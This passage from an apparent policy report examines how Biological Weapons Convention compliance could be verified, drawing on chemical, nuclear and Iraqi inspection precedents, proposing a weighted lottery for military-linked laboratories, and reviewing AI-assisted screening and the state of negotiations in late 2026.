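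In 2015, experts from Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands assessed one another's reports, then met to clear up questions and visited declared laboratories to see whether the reports were accurate. The three countries are close allies with little reason to suspect one another, so the review did not test whether the method works between rivals. But it made the written reports more valuable, because each government knew that foreign specialists would compare its answers with what they saw in the laboratories.

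### Who is persuaded

The limited evidence on rivals is discouraging. The Lugar visit did not end Russia's accusations, and the exchanges of the 1990s left Russia and its Western partners still suspicious of each other. Neither case shows what would happen if a rival joined a well-designed visit on terms it had helped to write. China attended the peer reviews in France and, in 2017, Morocco, but in 2022 it still maintained that voluntary measures should contribute to a binding verification agreement "rather than hinder" it. Cuba and Iran have also questioned the value of peer reviews, and Iran has warned that they could create a false sense of assurance.

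States outside a dispute may be easier to persuade. Nine of the 17 governments that sent people to the Lugar Center put their names to the working paper on the results. They included Colombia, Iraq, Malaysia and Mali as well as Germany, Britain and the United States. That is a modest public commitment, and some of the nine probably trusted Georgia before they came. The other eight may have had doubts or not wanted to offend Russia. Persuading such governments could be worthwhile even if the accuser never changes its mind, because an accusation does less damage when few states believe it.

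Georgia also had its own citizens in mind. Civil.ge's *Foreign Experts* reported that the health minister told reporters on the first day that the visit would demonstrate "what we have known very well". Announcing the result before the visitors had finished probably did not help convince sceptics. Press coverage brought the findings to Georgians who would never read a United Nations working paper, but it does not show whether they believed them.

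The clearest reported benefit is to the officials who compile the accounts. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that gathering the information had taught them about their own country's laboratories, research and gaps in regulation. Such knowledge can matter for security, as the White House's ignorance of the Nevada plant showed, but a government could gain it from a report that it never published or sent abroad.

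Espona recommends that hosts plan from the outset how they will measure a visit's longer-term effects. One inexpensive way would be to ask both participating and non-participating governments to list their specific concerns about the laboratory before the visit, then ask them a year later which concerns remain.

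## Whether an equal rule can still look hardest where the risk is greatest

Governments that host voluntary visits choose which laboratory to show. If BWC members made visits compulsory, they would need another way to choose, because no inspectorate could examine every military-linked laboratory in the world. Choosing by country would send inspectors where suspicion is strongest, but the suspected states would have little reason to agree. Choosing by activity might avoid this problem. Every state would have the same duty, and in any country an army laboratory studying dangerous pathogens would get more visits than a hospital laboratory.

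Arms control offers three precedents. The chemical weapons treaty binds all its members equally, and its inspectors go most often to the most sensitive plants. The nuclear treaty exempts five powers from the inspections it requires of all other members. In Iraq after 1991, the UN Security Council imposed inspections on a single country.

### How chemical inspectors choose their sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, which are inspected by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Every member must declare the same kinds of site, but the number of inspections depends on what those sites make or use. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Members may make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, only in small amounts for purposes such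 as medicine and protection. Inspectors regularly visit the few places that make them. Plants that handle the more common chemicals on the other two schedules get fewer visits, and the smallest plants get none.

The OPCW uses a weighted lottery to choose which sites to inspect among ordinary chemical plants that handle no listed chemicals. The weights reflect what it knows about each plant and the need to spread inspections geographically, and the treaty caps how many of these inspections a country must host each year. Germany gets far more inspections than Kiribati, without anyone having to call it a suspect, because it has far more chemical plants.

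The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system also covers defence laboratories. Britain declares its work with Schedule 1 chemicals at Porton Down, and OPCW inspectors check it, but no international inspector has a right to enter the biological laboratories on the same site. The United States, Russia and China also accepted chemical inspections, so military secrecy alone cannot explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections.

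Inspecting declared sites chosen by lottery cannot uncover an undeclared one. To find undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. By contrast, a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a Council investigation into biological weapons.

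From 1997 to at least 2025, no member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requested a challenge inspection, although some had reason to. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. It asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not ask for an inspection of Russian laboratories. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could present the result as an acquittal. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence to tell inspectors where to look, and can expect a request in return. The longer members leave the procedure unused, the more hostile a first request would seem.

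The treaty's equal wording has not prevented exemptions either. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives hosts no such right. If Russia or China passed the same law, American officials would be in a poor position to object.

The OPCW's way of selecting sites would suit biology better than its quantity thresholds. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to what a chemical plant could contribute to an arsenal, but the amount of a pathogen in a freezer tells inspectors little, because a laboratory can grow more from a small sample and destroy it before they arrive. Many dangerous pathogens also occur naturally, so hospitals and veterinary laboratories have good reason to keep them. A biological rule would have to rank laboratories by features that are harder to change quickly, such as their buildings, sponsors and projects.

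### Nuclear safeguards and the offer of 1967

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives its members unequal duties. States without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their civilian nuclear material. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation. West Germany, Japan and Italy objected during the negotiations because they feared that inspectors would slow their nuclear industries and learn their commercial secrets, while their American competitors would not have to be inspected.

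President Lyndon Johnson tried to meet this objection on 2 December 1967. He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, once inspections under the treaty began. Britain made a similar offer within days, and the other three nuclear powers eventually followed. The American agreement took effect only in 1980. The IAEA may inspect any site on the lists that these governments supply, but it inspects few of them because its budget is limited and it would learn little by checking whether a state that openly has nuclear weapons is diverting civilian material to make them.

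Johnson's offer probably helped bring industrial countries into the treaty, because it answered their complaint about competition. It did not remove the wider resentment. India never joined, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh condemned "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Many members also complain that the five powers have been slow to pursue the disarmament the treaty calls for.

A biological offer on Johnson's terms would open civilian laboratories but exempt the ones that matter most, the defence laboratories that other states ask about. A more useful offer would name defence laboratories that the United States would open as soon as the same rule applied to Russia and China. The BWC has an advantage over the nuclear treaty here, because it bans biological weapons for every member and so gives no government a status that entitles it to an exemption.

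The IAEA has also tried to tailor its inspections to each country, doing fewer routine checks where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity and planning its work from a broad picture of each state's nuclear programme. From about 2012, Russia and others objected that this could let politics and rivals' intelligence influence where inspectors went. The IAEA replied that it relied on technical factors. Scoring countries on biological risk would provoke the same argument, which is a reason to score laboratories instead and to publish the formula.

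### What inspectors could do in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than either treaty gives. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. The inspectors could enter any site, interview staff, copy documents and fly over the country. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it had met the Council's terms.

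Inspectors took four years to uncover Iraq's biological programme. They visited Al Hakam, its main production plant, in 1991, and Iraq told them that it made animal feed. The strongest evidence against this came from foreign suppliers, which had sold Iraq far more laboratory material than its hospitals could plausibly have used. Iraqi officials could not explain where the material had gone. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons, but denied having filled any. The following month Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

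No general treaty could reproduce the conditions that made this possible. Iraq had just lost a war and badly needed to sell oil, and no permanent member of the Security Council protected it with a veto. The inspectors' position weakened as the permanent members became less united in the late 1990s, and UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998.

Some of UNSCOM's methods would still work under an equal rule. Iraq could not rewrite records that foreign suppliers held, and repeated visits let inspectors compare each explanation it gave with the previous one. BWC members could agree to report exports of certain equipment and let inspectors return to a site with its earlier declarations. But a single visit might achieve very little, since inspectors had been inside the weapons plant at Al Hakam and could not prove what it was.

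### What should bring a laboratory under the rule

Containment level is the easiest trigger to check, because sealed laboratories need ventilation that is hard to hide and most countries already use similar biosafety levels. But a rule limited to level 4 would miss the German army's institute in Munich, while one covering level 3 and above would include many hospital and university laboratories with no military link.

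Defence funding is a better trigger for the rule because it fits the rule's purpose more closely and budgets leave records. A government could avoid this trigger by paying through a health ministry or an academy of sciences. Even an honest government might leave out important work if the rule mentioned only defence ministries. For example, the CIA ran Clear Vision, the project in which the United States secretly built a model germ bomb.

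The type of work is closer to the actual risk than the containment level or the pathogens used, but it is also harder to define. A project can change direction halfway through, and a precise description may reveal what a country cannot defend against. Still, a rule that ignored the type of work would have missed the Pentagon's secret plant in Nevada, which used only harmless substitutes for germs and so would not have needed high containment or dangerous pathogens.

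A workable rule therefore needs all three triggers. One such rule would require every BWC member to publish an entry for each laboratory, at home or abroad, that its armed forces, defence ministry or intelligence agencies run, staff or fund to work with dangerous pathogens at level 3 or above. Members would also have to declare any project in which these bodies build a model of a weapon or a production plant, even with harmless substitutes. Each entry would give the laboratory's name, sponsor, host country and general purpose. If the sponsor and the host were different countries, both would have to file an entry. Inspectors could see floor plans and lists of strains during a visit, but the public entry would include neither.

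Inspectors would then choose sites by lottery. Each entry would get one ticket, plus two more if the armed forces ran the laboratory or posted staff there, three more if the laboratory had maximum containment, and four more if it built models of weapons or did research that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. No country would get extra tickets because of its reputation.

Suppose that members declared 1,000 laboratories, of which 800 held one ticket, 160 held three and 40 held ten. With 1,680 tickets in all and 60 visits a year, each ticket would carry about a 3.6 per cent annual chance of a visit. A laboratory with one ticket could expect inspectors about once in 28 years, which is the average that supporters of the 2001 protocol estimated for it. A laboratory with ten could expect them about once in three years. The 40 laboratories with ten tickets would make up 4 per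 cent of the list but receive almost a quarter of the visits.

### Three laboratories under the draft rule

The table applies this rule to a military institute, a civilian university laboratory with defence funding and a funded laboratory abroad. The first is the Munich institute as visitors found it in 2016, and the third is Georgia's Lugar Center as visitors found it in 2018. The university laboratory is imaginary, and so are the totals used to calculate the percentages.

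| Laboratory | Who reports it | Tickets | Chance of a visit each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeswehr institute, Munich | Germany | 3 | 11% |
| University laboratory at level 3 with one defence grant | Its own government | 1 | 4% |
| The same, if the grant pays for research that could make a pathogen more harmful | Its own government | 5 | 18% |
| Lugar Center, with an American military unit | United States and Georgia | 3 | 11% |

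The Munich institute would have little new to report, because Germany already publishes more than the rule would require. The main change is that Germany could no longer choose the date or the visitors. Russia's Sergiev Posad-6 would start with the same three tickets, but would have six if its new buildings contain maximum containment laboratories, as their size and ventilation suggest they might. With six tickets, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of a visit each year, for reasons that would apply equally to an American army laboratory of the same kind.

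The university laboratory is the hardest case because a single small grant would put it on a public list of military-linked sites, and some scientists might refuse defence money to avoid this. Members could set a minimum grant, but sponsors could then split a large project into several small ones. A short entry would be better, with any visit limited to the rooms and records that the grant supports. If the same laboratory took up riskier research, it would hold more tickets than the army institute in Munich. Some officials would find that odd, but it follows from ranking laboratories by what they do.

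For the Lugar Center, the United States and Georgia would each file an entry, and other members could compare the two. A mismatch might be innocent, since the sponsor may describe one project while the host describes the whole building, but it would still give other governments something specific to ask about. Under the rule, inspectors would need Georgia's consent to enter, so neither the United States nor Russia could decide who went in.

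At all three laboratories, managed access would work as it did during the 2016 Munich visit, when staff had to explain any closed room and offer an alternative. The university might protect unpublished research, and the army institute might protect its staff's names. To discourage abuse, members could add a ticket for the following year whenever a host closed a room without offering an alternative, and also for late or missing entries. States that behaved badly would then get more visits, as supporters of targeted demands want, but only for conduct that the rule defined beforehand.

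### Poorer states and reluctant rivals

Some governments would need time before they could comply. In 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group considered a deadline of 60 days for each member's first declaration. A state whose officials have no legal power to question laboratories would find that very hard to meet. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft is more lenient about the annual CBM reports. It would encourage states in difficulty to report step by step until they can submit a complete report, and would set up a training programme for them. Under the draft rule, a poorer state could name its laboratories in the first year and supply the other details by the third. Laboratories run by the armed forces themselves should get no extension, because a defence ministry can order its staff to answer.

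Phasing in the duties would not help when a state is able to comply but is waiting for its rival to go first. The rule could instead take effect only once certain rivals had joined. The BWC had such a condition, requiring ratification by 22 states, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. But this kind of condition can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 states it names, and after 30 years it is still not in force.

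The more states that are named as having to join before the rule takes effect, the less likely it is to start. If each had a 95 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance of all joining would be 86 per cent for three states but only 10 per cent for 44. Members could name only the United States, Russia and China. Any of the three could still block the rule for everyone, so the text should let the other members start without them after a few years. A state that stayed out could not send inspectors or read restricted information, which is a modest penalty but more than a state now faces for failing to report.

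### Checking declarations from outside

The lottery gives a dishonest government a strong reason to leave its worst laboratory off the list. Open-source analysis, which uses only information anyone can obtain, might make leaving it off riskier. Analysts can buy satellite images of almost any country and read scientific papers, patents, building tenders and job advertisements without asking its government. They can watch Israel, Egypt and Syria, which are outside the BWC, as easily as its members. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University have used public sources to map maximum containment laboratories around the world.

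Monitoring public sources needs nobody's consent, but it reveals more about some countries than others. The United States publishes many of its defence contracts in searchable databases, while China restricted foreign access to its leading academic database in 2023. A simple count might well find more worrying projects at American universities than at Chinese army institutes. Analysts could reduce this bias by comparing each laboratory with its own past. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing deserves more attention than one that has never published much. Analysts should also ask the government concerned to comment before releasing their findings, and withhold the addresses of laboratories in a war zone.

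The findings would be most useful for testing declarations. If an army institute put up ten new buildings and its government declared none of them, any member could ask why. The draft rule could give the government 60 days to answer. If the answer was inadequate, inspectors would visit unless three-quarters of a council voted to stop them, as in the chemical treaty. To avoid creating another procedure that members are afraid to use, they could let the inspectors raise questions themselves and expect them to do so several times a year. A government would be less insulted by a question from an international official than by one from a rival, and less still if such questions were routine.

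These measures would not reliably find a small programme inside an existing building whose staff published nothing. Inspections, trade records and a defector exposed Iraq's programme, and defectors exposed the Soviet one. An equal rule would still depend partly on people willing to talk, so it should let inspectors use evidence from defectors. Russia wanted to exclude such evidence from the 2001 protocol.

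### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

The closest thing to a follow-up was a lunchtime event that the United States and Germany held during the working group's August 2026 session. According to UNODA, speakers would discuss "near-term, practical applications of AI" for carrying out the treaty, as well as longer-term uses once the models were more mature and more data were available. The event's description doesn't mention verification or Trump's speech. This agenda was much more modest than a system to enforce the treaty, though it may be a more realistic place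 to start.

By late 2026, AI models could already do much of the reading that officials neglect. A model could compare 20 years of a country's CBM reports, in any of the six languages, and list the changes. It could also match a sponsor's entries with a host's, or search scientific papers for laboratories that no government had declared. Data are a bigger obstacle than the models, because most CBM reports are closed to the public, members leave a good deal out of them, and models can't recover information that governments never wrote down.

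False alarms would be another problem, because illegal programmes are presumably rare. Suppose a tool screened 1,000 laboratories, two of which were working on weapons. If it flagged 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and 5 per cent of the innocent ones, it would flag about 52, and on average fewer than two of those would be guilty. Such a list might help inspectors decide what to ask about, but it would be almost worthless as grounds for an accusation.

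Russia and China are also unlikely to trust a system that the United States builds and runs. If the tool used only public data and its makers published the method, each government could run it and check the results, or build its own. Adding secret American intelligence might make it more accurate, but other states would then have to trust results they couldn't check. A tool that uses only public data also needs no new treaty, which may be part of its appeal to an administration that has raised questions about legally binding measures.

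### Where the negotiations stood in December 2026

The draft report that BWC members have been negotiating contains no rule of this kind. It would create another working group, open to all members, to develop ways of checking compliance. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 version gives the new group a broad agenda, including mandatory declarations, checks at laboratories and from a distance, ways to investigate alleged breaches, and perhaps a permanent organisation. The draft report also encourages members to hold trial inspections with industry. The draft rule on laboratories would fit within that agenda, but the text does not commit any state to accept it.

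Members had agreed on about half of the report when their December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025). CBW Events also reported that one delegation there was so particular about wording that an observer in the room could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time. By the end of August 2026, members had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal talks, including the whole section on transparency and almost all of the agenda for the new group on verification.

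The result is less secure than it looks from these figures. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates in August that he had "no doubt" they would reopen agreed passages in December, according to the United Nations transcript. The remaining 6.5 per cent also includes some of the oldest disputes.

Members disagree about whether verification must be legally binding. Their 2022 mandate leaves the question open by referring to "possible legally-binding measures". CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February some delegations argued that no verification system was effective without legal force, while others saw value in combining binding and voluntary measures. In August, the United States also raised questions about the mandate's phrase. A voluntary system for military-linked laboratories would probably have the same weakness as the CBMs,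 under which a state faces no penalty for leaving out its most sensitive site.

In February the United States also proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which cover a member's own weapons. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and others pointed out that other articles contain prohibitions too. The narrower scope would be enough for most laboratory visits, since the main question is whether the work breaks Article I. It would be less suitable for laboratories abroad because it leaves out Article III, which forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons and so bears directly on work that one state funds in another.

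Much of what Iran and Russia contested in August had little to do with laboratories. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting shows that Iran wanted a paragraph on national trade rules to mention export control regimes, and that Russia kept a paragraph on scientific advice in brackets because it touched on decisions by consensus. The United States also held out on several points, sometimes alone. It opposed letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund.

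Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Moving the work there would help investigate attacks but not inspect laboratories. Investigations of alleged use are also in dispute, and in October Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN secretary-general to review how he conducts them, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

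The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 with the report still unfinished. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. The session is scheduled to end on 11 December. Members then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, when they have to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. If that conference creates the new group on verification, the group would, under the October 2025 draft, report to the following review conference, due in 2032, unless members call a special conference sooner.
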